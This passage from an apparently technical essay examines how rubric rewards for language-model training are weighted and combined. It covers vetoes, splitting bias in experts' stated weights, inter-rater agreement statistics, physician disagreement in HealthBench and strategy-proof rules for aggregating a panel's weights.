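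*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto for image questions. If the judge confirms that an answer commits a listed fault, the answer loses all credit, for both its conclusion and its merits. A failed call to the judge does not count as a violation. The language model that wrote the rubrics gave these faults only −1 or −2 points, but the veto makes those sizes irrelevant. Applied to the chest-pain rubric, the veto would cut answer C from 0.25 to 0 but leave A and B tied, because B's failure is an omission, not a listed fault. Rubric training raised the average of four benchmark scores from 66.25 to 68.04, but no comparison isolates the veto's effect.

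*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that use software tools and scores them on four dimensions: tool use, the arguments passed to tools, the final response and helpfulness. An agent that breaks a strict criterion gets a penalty score for that whole dimension, but the reward still averages the dimensions. For harmful requests, the first three have weights of 3.0, 0.5 and 2.5, and helpfulness has none. If the penalty is −1, the bottom of the scale, an agent that breaks a strict rule about arguments and is otherwise perfect still gets 0.83 out of 1. Training with this reward lowered Qwen3-8B's average risk score from 52.7% to 15.9%, while a simpler rule-based reward lowered it to 24.2%. This is good evidence for the reward as a whole, but not for strict criteria in particular.

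### Wrong verdicts

A veto magnifies the judge's mistakes. If an answer meets ten required criteria and each verdict is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the answer passes with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. The judge would reject about four in ten such answers. Yu and colleagues measured a similar effect with their judge, which was right on 95.0% of criteria. With about three criteria per answer, it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers.

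Hard gates have also done worse than sums in training. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, had a language model mark which criteria depend on others. For example, credit for using evidence should depend on the facts being right. A hard gate removes all credit for a criterion if its prerequisite fails, while their method, GEAR, removes only part of it. With one prerequisite, the criterion's credit is multiplied by

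$$q + (1-q)\lambda$$

where $q$ is the estimated probability that the answer meets the prerequisite and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. They set $\lambda$ to 0.2 for strong prerequisites. If emergency care were a strong prerequisite for the three lesser merits, B would score 0.10 and A would still score 0.50. If the judge were only half sure that an answer urged emergency care, its lesser merits would keep 60% of their credit.

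With the same rubrics and judge, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 on three benchmarks after training on a plain sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with GEAR. The three methods ranked in the same order with Llama-3.1-8B. But in human-labelled cases, the hard gates kept only 23% of the credit that answers deserved, compared with 65% for GEAR. That is unusually harsh, so a few well-chosen vetoes would probably lower scores less than these gates did.

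Vetoes also reverse rankings less often than the 60% figure suggests. When the same 95% judge scores an answer that meets all ten criteria and another that misses exactly one, a sum of equal points ranks the better answer higher 70% of the time and lower 7% of the time. An all-or-nothing rule ranks it higher 58% of the time and lower 1% of the time, because most of its mistakes are ties.

Designers can reduce wrong vetoes by requiring fewer criteria. With two required criteria instead of ten, 90% of good answers pass. Designers can also use programs instead of a judge, as Loye and colleagues do for every check except whether the agent refused. Requiring two independent verdicts before a veto would let 97.5% of good answers pass all ten criteria, but would catch only 90% of real failures instead of 95%. However, repeated verdicts from one judge are not fully independent.

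### Rewards that never vary

A policy also learns little from all-or-nothing rewards early in training. If it meets each of ten criteria half the time, independently, it meets all ten in an average of one answer in 1,024. Fewer than 2% of groups of 16 answers would contain a success, and in the rest every reward would be zero. A sum of points would still distinguish an answer that meets seven criteria from one that meets three.

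When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put the whole checklist in a single group, all the answers in 63% to 66% of the sampled sets received the same reward. The policy still learned, matching ProRubric on appropriateness with slightly lower coverage. Dividing the checklist into several groups or giving partial credit provides more signal, but both allow passing some items to partly offset failing others.

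### Who decides what deserves a veto

If one physician gives a criterion 3 points and another gives it 9, a rubric writer can settle on 6, but there is no midpoint between a veto and no veto. One physician may consider asking about medicines optional while another considers it essential, and the choice determines whether an otherwise excellent answer that doesn't ask scores near the top or gets nothing. Supporters of vetoes reply that using a weighted sum also means taking a position on this question, because it lets enough points elsewhere make up for any failure.

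That reply is strongest when experts choose the vetoes themselves. In ProRubric, a language model wrote the groups and failure clauses, and the validation checked their structure but not their medical content. For the car-accident patient, the emergency group fails if the answer doesn't say to avoid eating and drinking. An answer that sends the patient straight to hospital but omits this advice would lose all 59 points, as would one that tells the patient to stay at home.

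## Whether experts' stated weights reflect what they think matters

Careful elicitation works only if people can turn their priorities into numbers. Nobody can look up a person's true weights to check this, so researchers ask for the same weights in two ways, or change something that ought to affect the weights, and compare the answers. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert point out in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (2018) that when two methods disagree, we can't tell which set of weights is closer to what the person thinks.

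### Weights that ignore the range

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments testing whether people give a criterion more weight when its range widens, as value theory requires. Direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. Swing weights and trade-off weights did, but by less than the theory requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, had already found that people adjusted their weights too little under both methods they tested, although a regression procedure did better than asking for ratios directly.

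Most rubric writers use direct rating, the method that did worst. So a physician who gives emergency care 10 points is probably rating how much emergency care matters in general, rather than how much mentioning it improves an answer.

Stating the range may not be enough to fix this. In an internet experiment that Pöyhönen reports in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), some participants saw the ranges in their AHP questions and others did not, but the two groups' weights did not clearly differ. She attributes the lack of difference partly to the experiment's design.

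### Numbers that mostly give an order

Pöyhönen's explanation is that people use numbers to rank the criteria, and that the method largely determines how far apart the numbers are. People who start from 10 points in SMART tend to continue with multiples of ten, such as 20, 40 and 70. In swing weighting, which starts from 100, the same person may continue with 90, 80 and 70. The top criterion gets 50% of the weight in the first case and 29% in the second.

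She found the same habit with words. Participants in an AHP experiment chose "strongly more important" for 22% of comparisons when the phrase stood for a ratio of 5, and for 18% when it stood for a ratio of 2.33. They evidently paid little attention to the ratio the phrase stood for.

If rubric writers behave like this, which answer scores higher can depend on the point scale they are offered. In the next table, the four merits of the chest-pain rubric stay in the same order, but their points come from different scales. Answer A's only merit is that it urges emergency care, and answer B has the other three.

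| Points available | Emergency care, warning signs, medicines, plain language | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1 to 10 | 10, 5, 3, 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 3, 5 or 10, as in BankerToolBench | 10, 5, 3, 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

A physician who had only the criteria's order of importance in mind could have written any of these rubrics. This favors the simpler approach of asking experts to rank the criteria and using a formula to set the weights, since everyone can then at least see where the weights come from.

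### Splitting a criterion

Dividing a topic into more criteria tends to increase its total weight, an effect known as splitting bias. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight attributes belonging to three objectives, which were split into a total of three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques but was somewhat weaker with those that inferred weights from holistic judgments.

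Marttunen and colleagues list five experiments on splitting bias, all of which found that split and unsplit objectives received different weights. One of them, *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008), concerned a real decision about regulating a lake and river system, with local residents and university students as participants. Marttunen and colleagues also report that the bias has appeared even when experimenters told people to watch out for it.

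The writer of the chest-pain rubric can move weight away from emergency care without changing its 10 points. Suppose the writer replaces "names warning signs", worth 5 points, with three criteria for particular signs, worth 3 points each. Three points looks modest for a warning sign, but the topic is now worth 9 points and the merits total 24. Answers A and B tied under the old rubric, but if B names all three signs, it now wins by 14/24 to 10/24, or 0.58 to 0.42.

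Importance labels make the problem worse because each part of a divided criterion keeps the label's full value. With the label values from *Rubrics as Rewards*, B led A by 0.69 to 0.59 when the warning signs were a single Important criterion. Splitting them into three Important criteria would widen the gap, with B at 0.78 and A at 0.41.

Ranking the criteria does not solve the problem either. With rank-order centroid weights, A beat B by 0.52 to 0.48 when there were four criteria. With six, the top criterion gets only 0.41, so A loses by 0.41 to 0.59. The combined weight of the three warning signs rises from 0.27 to 0.50 if the physician ranks them second, third and fourth. It falls to 0.19 if the physician ranks them last because each is now a small item.

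Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain the bias by anchoring. They suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust towards their real preferences, but not far enough. A simplified version of this idea is

$$s_j = (1-\lambda)\,t_j + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $s_j$ is the share of the weight that a person states for criterion $j$, $t_j$ is the share that reflects their preferences, $n$ is the number of criteria and $\lambda$ is the pull of equal shares. If $\lambda = 0.3$, dividing one of four criteria into three raises its topic's stated share by 0.3 × (3/6 − 1/4), or 7.5 percentage points, although the person's preferences haven't changed.

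The same equation can correct the weights. If one person gives weights before and after a split, an analyst can estimate $\lambda$ from the change and solve for $t_j$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the physician's shares of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 become 0.61, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.04, and A beats B by 0.61 to 0.39. Jacobi and Hobbs fitted their own model to weights from a group of electric utility employees, with two sets from each person, and the results supported the anchoring explanation. The drawback for rubrics is that every expert would have to weight the criteria at least twice.

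An average correction may also be wrong for a particular expert. In data that Pöyhönen reports, the average share of one objective was 0.53 in one version of the question and 0.64 in a version that divided that objective into four parts. But one person in that average gave it nearly the same share in both versions, 0.77 and 0.79. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) found that dividing an attribute can raise or lower its weight and even change its rank.

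A similar bias appears when money is at stake. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) ran a preregistered online experiment in which people chose between risky options for real payoffs. Dividing one possible event into smaller events made people about 19.5 percentage points more likely to choose the option that did better in that event, though further splits had progressively smaller effects. The experiment measured choices rather than stated weights, but it makes splitting bias harder to dismiss as carelessness by people with little incentive to be careful.

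### Anchoring on the reference criterion

The trade-off procedure doesn't require people to state how important each criterion is, but its results depend on which criterion the analyst uses for comparison. Sun and colleagues recruited 336 people in six European countries through Prolific, an online research platform, and asked them to weigh up flats by monthly rent (€600 to €1,500), commuting distance (5 to 15 kilometres) and distance to a shopping centre (100 to 500 metres).

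Suppose rent matters most to someone and commuting comes second. In one version of the procedure, the person starts from the highest rent and lowers it until the saving is worth as much as going from the longest commute to the shortest. If they stop too soon, a small saving appears to match the whole improvement in commuting, so commuting gets too little weight. In the other version, the person starts from the longest commute and shortens it until the improvement is worth as much as living next to the shops. If they stop too soon here, a small improvement in commuting appears to match living next to the shops, so commuting gets too much weight.

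The best-worst version combines both sets of judgments. The table gives the average weights, with attributes grouped by each participant's own ranking.

| Attribute | Compared with the most important | Compared with the least important | Best-worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

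The same people answered both versions, but the middle attribute's weight is about a fifth higher in the second than in the first. For one participant, the two weights differed by 0.66.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the best-worst version reduces the bias. That is plausible if the two errors are about the same size, but the experiment can't confirm it because the participants' true weights are unknown. A compromise between two answers lies between them whether or not it is more accurate. With three attributes, the least important one also necessarily has the same weight as in the second version.

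Rezaei, one of the researchers, had earlier used an estimation task with known correct weights. Sun and colleagues report that people using either SMART or swing weighting gave too little weight to the more important attributes and too much to the less important ones. This is the most direct evidence of error in these experiments, and it fits the idea that people stay too close to equal shares. If physicians do the same, their points understate how much more emergency care matters than plain language.

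### From students choosing flats to professionals writing rubrics

None of these participants was writing a rubric. Marttunen and colleagues note that most of the experiments used students making hypothetical decisions with only a few objectives. Students may be better with numbers than most people but have little reason to think hard about their preferences. Some participants in the lake study treated the task as an arithmetic problem and tried to minimize the bias.

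Jacobi and Hobbs found the bias among utility employees, even though professionals know more about the consequences and may care more about the result. Doctors may show it too, because medical training does not include practice in putting numbers on trade-offs.

Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same biases in 61 real applications in environmental and energy planning, with 230 sets of weights. Stakeholders supplied the weights in 33 cases and experts in 17. The researchers found no general tendency towards equal weights, which counts against applying the anchoring correction everywhere. They did find signs of a bias linked to how many parts an objective had. In almost all of the applications, people weighted the main objectives first and then divided each objective's weight among its parts, so each part tended to get more weight when there were fewer of them. The data are observational,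 so some of the parts that got more weight may have deserved it.

If a rubric gives each category a fixed weight and splits it evenly among that category's criteria, an essential criterion in a long list can end up with very little weight. For example, if two categories each get half of the total and one has two criteria while the other has ten, each criterion in the first gets 0.25 and each in the second gets 0.05.

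These biases probably run in the same direction for rubric writers, though their exact sizes probably differ. Rubric writers often work under conditions that favor bias, because they rate items directly, without stated ranges, and usually without an analyst to question inconsistent answers. Pöyhönen warned in 1998 that the laboratory results apply most readily to surveys, where people give weights on paper without further discussion. In a small experiment she ran, learning more about the method reduced the biases, so training rubric writers may help.

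### Comparing rubric weights with a panel

The most direct study of real rubrics comes from Snorkel AI, a company that sells data for training and testing models. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* examined 60 human-written rubrics, 30 from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and 30 from Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. Its measures start with Lawshe's content validity ratio, which dates from 1975. Each of $N$ panellists says whether a criterion is essential, and if $n_e$ of them say yes, the ratio is

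$$CVR = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if every panellist says yes, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do. With five panellists, four yes votes give 0.6. The rank correlation between these ratios and the rubrics' weights averaged only 0.195 across 48 rubrics and was negative in 10 of them. The paper describes those 10 as weighting their criteria backwards. Another 12 rubrics had the same ratio for every criterion, so there was no ranking to compare.

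GPT-5.5 simulated the "expert panel" behind these figures. For each task, it wrote five one-line profiles, such as an interventional cardiologist and a documentation auditor for a review of ambulance records, and then voted in the role of each. Because the five votes share one model's knowledge and blind spots, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five professionals. The study establishes that the experts' weights only loosely match GPT-5.5's judgments of what is essential, but it can't show which of the two is wrong.

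The researchers repeated some of their tests with three other models, but not the comparison with experts' weights. When they deliberately moved weight from essential to inessential criteria, the correlation fell from 0.19 to −0.52. This confirms only that the measure responds to weights that are bad by the simulated panel's judgment, because the panel had decided which criteria were essential.

Chance could also explain the 10 negative correlations, so those rubrics may be no worse than the others. The rubrics averaged about 15 criteria, judging by how many the researchers added when they duplicated half of them. If the true correlation were 0.2 in every rubric, the measured correlation would be negative by chance in about 11 of 48 rubrics of that length. "Essential" also doesn't mean the same as "important". Saving a file under the right name can be essential, because the work fails without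 it, and still deserve fewer points than the analysis inside the file.

Failure score retention, the paper's measure of how much of the score can survive one essential failure, is

$$FSR = \max_{i \in C}\left(1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the set of criteria that most of the panel calls essential. Retention averaged 0.95 over the human-written rubrics, so on average an answer could fail something essential and still get 95% of the marks. But retention is determined by the lightest essential criterion. In the chest-pain rubric, it rises from 0.60 to 0.92 if a panel calls plain language essential as well as emergency care, even though emergency care is still worth 10 points. A rubric with 20 equally weighted essential criteria also has a retention of 0.95. The measure is therefore more useful for a few criteria that human experts have named as critical than for every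 criterion that gets three votes out of five.

### What supervisors' weights changed

The obvious remedy is to replace a developer's guesses with weights from practitioners. *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 84 thesis supervisors, mostly working in Germany, who divided 100% among the criteria for each of five thesis chapters (35 criteria in all). The study compared their weights with the defaults in RubiSCoT, an AI grading system whose developers had set them by judgment.

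The default weights differed from the supervisors' average weights by a mean of 4.3 percentage points per criterion. The largest gap was in the introduction, where the default weight for academic positioning was 16 points higher than the supervisors' average. The supervisors cared more about framing the problem and choosing relevant literature. For research design, the average gap was only 1.7 points.

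The researchers then regraded 80 theses with the supervisors' weights. With the default weights, the system's chapter scores differed from the human scores by 11.18% on average. Using one set of supervisors' weights for all degree types changed this to 11.16%, and using a separate set for each of the four types lowered it to 10.85%, a drop that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). For the 70 theses with two human graders, the graders' scores differed by only 4.44%.

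This gives some support to simple weights, since even large changes to the weights hardly affected the scores. Most of the gap between the system and the human graders probably comes from how each judges the criteria. But the test is weak evidence about whether individual supervisors know their own priorities, because the supervisors surveyed were not matched to those who had graded the theses, and the weights were averages. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that averages drift towards equal weights and don't describe individuals. A better test would have each supervisor weight the criteria and then grade theses, to see whether the weights predict that supervisor's grades.

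### Whether an expert made the judgment at all

All of this assumes that the weights came from the expert. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by 404 Media, that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Two of the three contractors he interviewed about OpenAI projects said this had happened, and one said it happened "all the time". According to internal documents, contractors must not use AI and reviewers should not rely on detection software. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

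The article gives no rate, and the work it describes includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers, not setting rubric weights. But experts who set weights face a similar temptation, because a language model can produce a plausible list of criteria and points in seconds. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

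Random weights make the average weights more equal, but a developer can notice them because they disagree with everyone else's. If several contractors copy their weights from the same AI model, those weights will tend to agree with each other, so they would score as the most reliable in the set on the usual consistency checks.

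## Whether expert disagreement is error or information

Rubrics usually draw on several experts, who disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion and how much the criterion should count. If one expert has made a mistake, a developer should correct it or reduce its effect by averaging the experts' judgments. But if the criterion is vague, or competent experts want different things from an answer, averaging hides the reason for the disagreement, which the developer needs to know.

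Research teams have treated expert disagreement both as error and as information. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three chief physicians checked the automated grading. The researchers compared each physician's verdicts with those the other two shared, and a fourth physician decided wherever those two differed. This method assumes that each case has a right verdict. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a researcher who had not worked with the community members applied rubrics shaped by their views. For images of a guide cane, agreement with a colleague's labels was only 0.64. Some criteria turned out to be underspecified, and the rubric's designers had been filling the gaps from their memories of the workshops. Having another person settle those labels would have resolved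 the disagreement without exposing the fault in the rubric.

### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which two graders match. It makes graders look reliable when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two graders who each marked a random 90% of answers "met" would still match 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_a$ is the raw agreement and the graders mark shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the answers "met", then

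$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Gwet's AC1 has the same form but uses the chance term $p_e = 2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average share marked "met". This term shrinks as verdicts become more lopsided, while kappa's grows.

Macro-F1, a measure from machine learning, averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. If both graders mark $a$ answers "met" and disagree on $b$ others, the F1 score for "met" is $2a/(2a+b)$. The score for "not met" is calculated the same way.

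The next table keeps raw agreement at 77.5% and changes only how often the graders say "met". The middle row uses the overall figures for HealthBench's physicians, as if every case had two graders.

| Share marked "met" | Kappa | AC1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 77% | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 85% | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call the fall in kappa a paradox, and some researchers prefer AC1 for this reason. The choice of statistic can change how agreement is described. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same ratings. The scale reproduced in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* labels the kappa "moderate"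 and the AC1 "substantial". But that scale was made for kappa, and its inventors admitted its cut-offs were arbitrary. Two graders who each marked 77% of answers "met" at random would have an AC1 of 0.45 and a kappa of zero, so an AC1 of 0.65 is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

When both graders mark the same share of criteria "met", kappa is exactly twice macro-F1 minus 1. Pairs of experts in *PRBench* averaged 0.813 on macro-F1 and 0.589 on kappa, which is close to what this formula predicts. The two figures describe the same level of agreement, but a reader who sees only macro-F1 may think the experts agreed much better than they did.

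### What HealthBench's physicians disagreed about

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) conducted the largest study of this kind, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. They analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of 34 widely used criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas modelled each verdict (1 for "met", 0 for "not met") as depending on how lenient the physician is in general and how easy the criterion is to meet.

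| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician's share is small, corresponding to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians say "met". Removing the verdicts of seven outlying physicians lowered the dispute rate by only 0.06 points, so a developer can't fix the problem by dismissing a few harsh graders. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a significant difference.

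Borgohain and Mariathas go too far in treating the residual as noise in physicians' judgment of particular cases, because their model has no term for the answer being graded. If two physicians agree that one answer urges emergency care and another doesn't, the difference between the answers still goes into the residual. The dispute rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the residual is noise. With two graders per case, the variance within cases is half the dispute rate, or about 0.11. Subtracting the part due to physicians' general leniency leaves about 0.108, roughly three-quarters of the residual. The remaining quarter reflects differences between answers that the graders agreed on.

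Even the part that is disagreement can be interpreted in more than one way. Exactly two graders judged 94.1% of cases, so nearly every dispute is one vote against one. If 87% of doctors would give one verdict on every case and 13% the other, perhaps by mistake, two graders would disagree about 22.5% of the time. The rate would be the same if doctors were unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly divided on the other 45%. The first pattern looks like error and the second like a real division of opinion, but two verdicts per case aren't enough to distinguish them. Four would be enough, because votes would split two against two in about 8% of cases under the first pattern and 17% under the second.

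No physician graded the same case twice, so the data also can't show whether doctors disagree because they consistently hold different views or because their individual judgments vary from one grading to the next. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that this kind of inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the residual, but they have no data to test the estimate.

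### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The best evidence that some disagreement is informative comes from a smaller set of 8,526 cases. Physicians had separately labelled the prompts by whether they involved uncertainty that more information could resolve.

| Type of prompt | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
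| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.55, whereas real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This is plausibly because doctors fill gaps in different ways. If a user writes only "my chest hurts", one doctor may picture a 25-year-old who has been lifting weights and another a 60-year-old smoker, and each grades the answer for the patient they imagined. When medicine has no settled answer, doctors may know this and agree on how a reply should handle it.

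The 2.55 figure combines missing context with ambiguous phrasing. A separate set of labels for insufficient context alone gave an odds ratio of 1.56. The main comparison also used prompt type as its only predictor, so part of the difference may come from the criteria physicians applied to those prompts.

Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the type of prompt explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement and conclude that most of it would remain even with better prompts. That statistic understates the possible benefit. If clearer prompts brought the third group down to 13.2%, the dispute rate in this set would fall from 19% to 13%. This assumes that the missing information causes the disputes, which only an experiment with rewritten prompts could establish.

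### Two groups of physicians in China

*ClinConsensus* compared two groups of physicians who graded the same answers by 11 models to 250 cases. With 30 criteria per case, this gives 82,500 matched pairs of verdicts. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, and the second had 45 physicians who were more senior. Macro-F1 between the groups ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across models and averaged 0.772.

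The groups in *ClinConsensus* marked 51.0% and 54.3% of criteria "met", so their raw agreement must have been around 77%. Raw agreement was almost the same in HealthBench, where the physicians said "met" 77% of the time. But the average macro-F1 in *ClinConsensus* converts to a kappa of about 0.54, compared with 0.36 for HealthBench. Someone comparing only raw agreement would think the two sets of verdicts were equally reliable.

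Despite their difference in seniority, the two groups were about equally lenient overall, which fits the small physician effect in HealthBench. Their disagreement was concentrated in particular answers. For a case about a patient with diabetes, high blood pressure and chest tightness, macro-F1 between the groups was 0.921 on Grok 4.1 Fast's answer and 0.253 on Claude Opus 4.6's. Random verdicts would give about 0.5, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the second figure. The disputed criteria required specific steps, such as the thresholds for seeking emergency care, while Claude's answer gave broad advice in the right direction. The groups evidently disagreed about whether that was enough to pass.

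A developer can fix this by rewriting the criterion to say whether general advice counts. The comparison between models is less clear because some of the gap may reflect who graded each model. Between 8 and 17 physicians graded each model in the first group, and between 4 and 31 in the second.

### Disagreement about weights

These studies did not test whether experts agree on how many points a criterion should be worth. HealthBench's graders judged only whether an answer met each criterion, and the criteria in *ClinConsensus* have no weights. *PRBench* had an independent expert review each rubric, with 93.9% agreement, but the expert was judging whether each criterion was clear and valid. An expert could agree that an answer should use plain language and still object to making that criterion worth 8 points.

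The survey of thesis supervisors by Gursahaney and colleagues came closest to measuring how much experts disagree about weights, because 84 people divided 100% among the same criteria. The researchers calculated how far the supervisors differed on each criterion but published only the averages. Lau and colleagues tested whether the weights matter by replacing BankerToolBench's scale of 1, 3, 5 and 10 points with others, including 1, 9, 25 and 100. They also tripled the weights in one category of criteria at a time, which can move a criterion above others that originally had more points. The ranking of models stayed fairly stable. But the researchers chose these alternatives themselves, so the test doesn't show how much bankers disagree about the weights.

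Disagreements over verdicts can partly cancel out when a rubric has many criteria. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of marking students' answers, human raters often had very low agreement on single criteria, but their total scores remained fairly stable. Disagreements over weights don't cancel out this way, because a weight affects every answer the rubric scores. If a physician gives plain language 8 points instead of 2, the reward favors plain language throughout training.

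### Combining a panel's weights

The simplest way to combine experts' judgments is to take the mean of their weights. If their errors are independent, the mean of five experts' weights has a fifth of the error variance of a single expert's. But the mean can also be a weighting that every expert rejects. If half the panel gives safety 80% of the weight and clarity 20%, and the other half does the reverse, the mean gives each 50%.

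Discussion can reveal that two physicians gave different weights because they had different bad answers in mind. It also lets the most senior or most confident person dominate. The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s, keeps answers anonymous to avoid this. The experts state their weights, see a summary of the group's weights and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. The weights usually converge, but convergence doesn't show whether the experts were persuaded or merely gave way. A developer who uses the method should keep the first-round weights, which show how far the experts disagreed before they saw each other's answers.

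Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do better on questions whose answers the analyst already knows. Each expert states a range for each quantity. The analyst scores the ranges on calibration, meaning whether they contain the true values as often as they should, and on how narrow they are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and an expert with very poor calibration gets no weight.

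This works for forecasts of volcanic eruptions or equipment failures, because a true value exists even if nobody knows it yet. There is no true value for how many points a rubric should give for plain language. A developer could test physicians on how often chest pain turns out to be a heart attack, but knowing more about heart attacks doesn't give a physician better priorities. The approach suits verdicts better, since developers can include answers that clearly meet or fail a criterion and check which experts judge them correctly.

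### Experts who exaggerate

Suppose five experts think a criterion's weight should be 20, 20, 25, 25 and 30, respectively. The mean is 24 and the median is 25. The last expert can raise the mean to 30 by reporting 60, but the median stays at 25. This expert can change the median only by reporting less than 25, which would move it further from 30.

Little is known about how often people who write rubrics do this. They might have reasons to, for example if a specialist feels colleagues neglect their field or nurses expect doctors to outvote them. An honest expert who uses a wider scale than everyone else has the same effect on the mean.

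The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median belongs to a family of rules for combining reports of a single quantity that give people no reason to lie, provided they prefer results closer to their own ideal. Each rule takes the median of the real reports and some fixed extra reports, called phantoms.

A rubric's weights must add up to 100, but the medians of the experts' weights for each criterion may not. In the next table, three invented physicians divide 100 points among three criteria from the chest-pain rubric.

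| | Emergency care | Warning signs | Plain language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Physician 2 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Physician 3 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Mean | 53.3 | 26.7 | 20 | 100 |
| Median | 50 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Median, rescaled | 62.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Independent markets | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

The medians add to only 80 because a different physician is in the middle for each criterion. Rescaling them to 100 brings back the incentive to lie. The rescaled weights differ from Physician 2's own by a total of 55 points. If Physician 2 reports 40, 10 and 50 instead, the rescaled weights become 57.1, 28.6 and 14.3, and the total difference falls to 51.4.

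Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, solved the equivalent problem for citizens dividing a public budget, using rules that move the phantoms. In one of these rules, independent markets, a panel of $n$ experts has $n+1$ phantoms, spaced evenly between zero and a ceiling. The ceiling rises until the medians of the real and phantom reports add up to 100. With the three physicians, the ceiling stops at 75, which puts the phantoms at 0, 25, 50 and 75. The weight for emergency care is the median of 0, 25, 40, 50, 50, 70 and 75, which is 50. The other two criteria get 25 each. Physician 2's trick no longer works, because it would change the result to 40, 30 and 30. That is 40 points from the weights this physician wants, compared with 30 points without the trick.

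Other moving-phantom rules make different compromises. Freeman and colleagues describe 100 voters who want the whole budget for one project and 99 who want it for another. The rule that minimises the total distance from everyone's wishes gives everything to the first project, while independent markets divides the budget almost equally, in proportion to the votes. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof that no truthful rule can guarantee this proportional split and also always avoid results that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. It offers a truthful, proportional rule that comes closer to voters' wishes than any earlier one, measured by how much the final budget overlaps with each person's preferred one. For a panel of five, this rule always achieves at least 69% of the greatest possible total overlap.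 *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) presents truthful rules that don't use moving phantoms, but their fairness guarantees are no better.

These guarantees assume that an expert cares only about the total difference, in points, between the final weights and their own. A physician who mainly wants emergency care to outweigh everything else combined would care far more about a drop from 51 points to 49 than about one from 70 to 68. The rules also assume that the list of criteria is fixed. An expert who can't gain by exaggerating a weight can still propose dividing a favorite topic into three criteria, which tends to increase the topic's total weight because of splitting bias.

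### Keeping the disagreement

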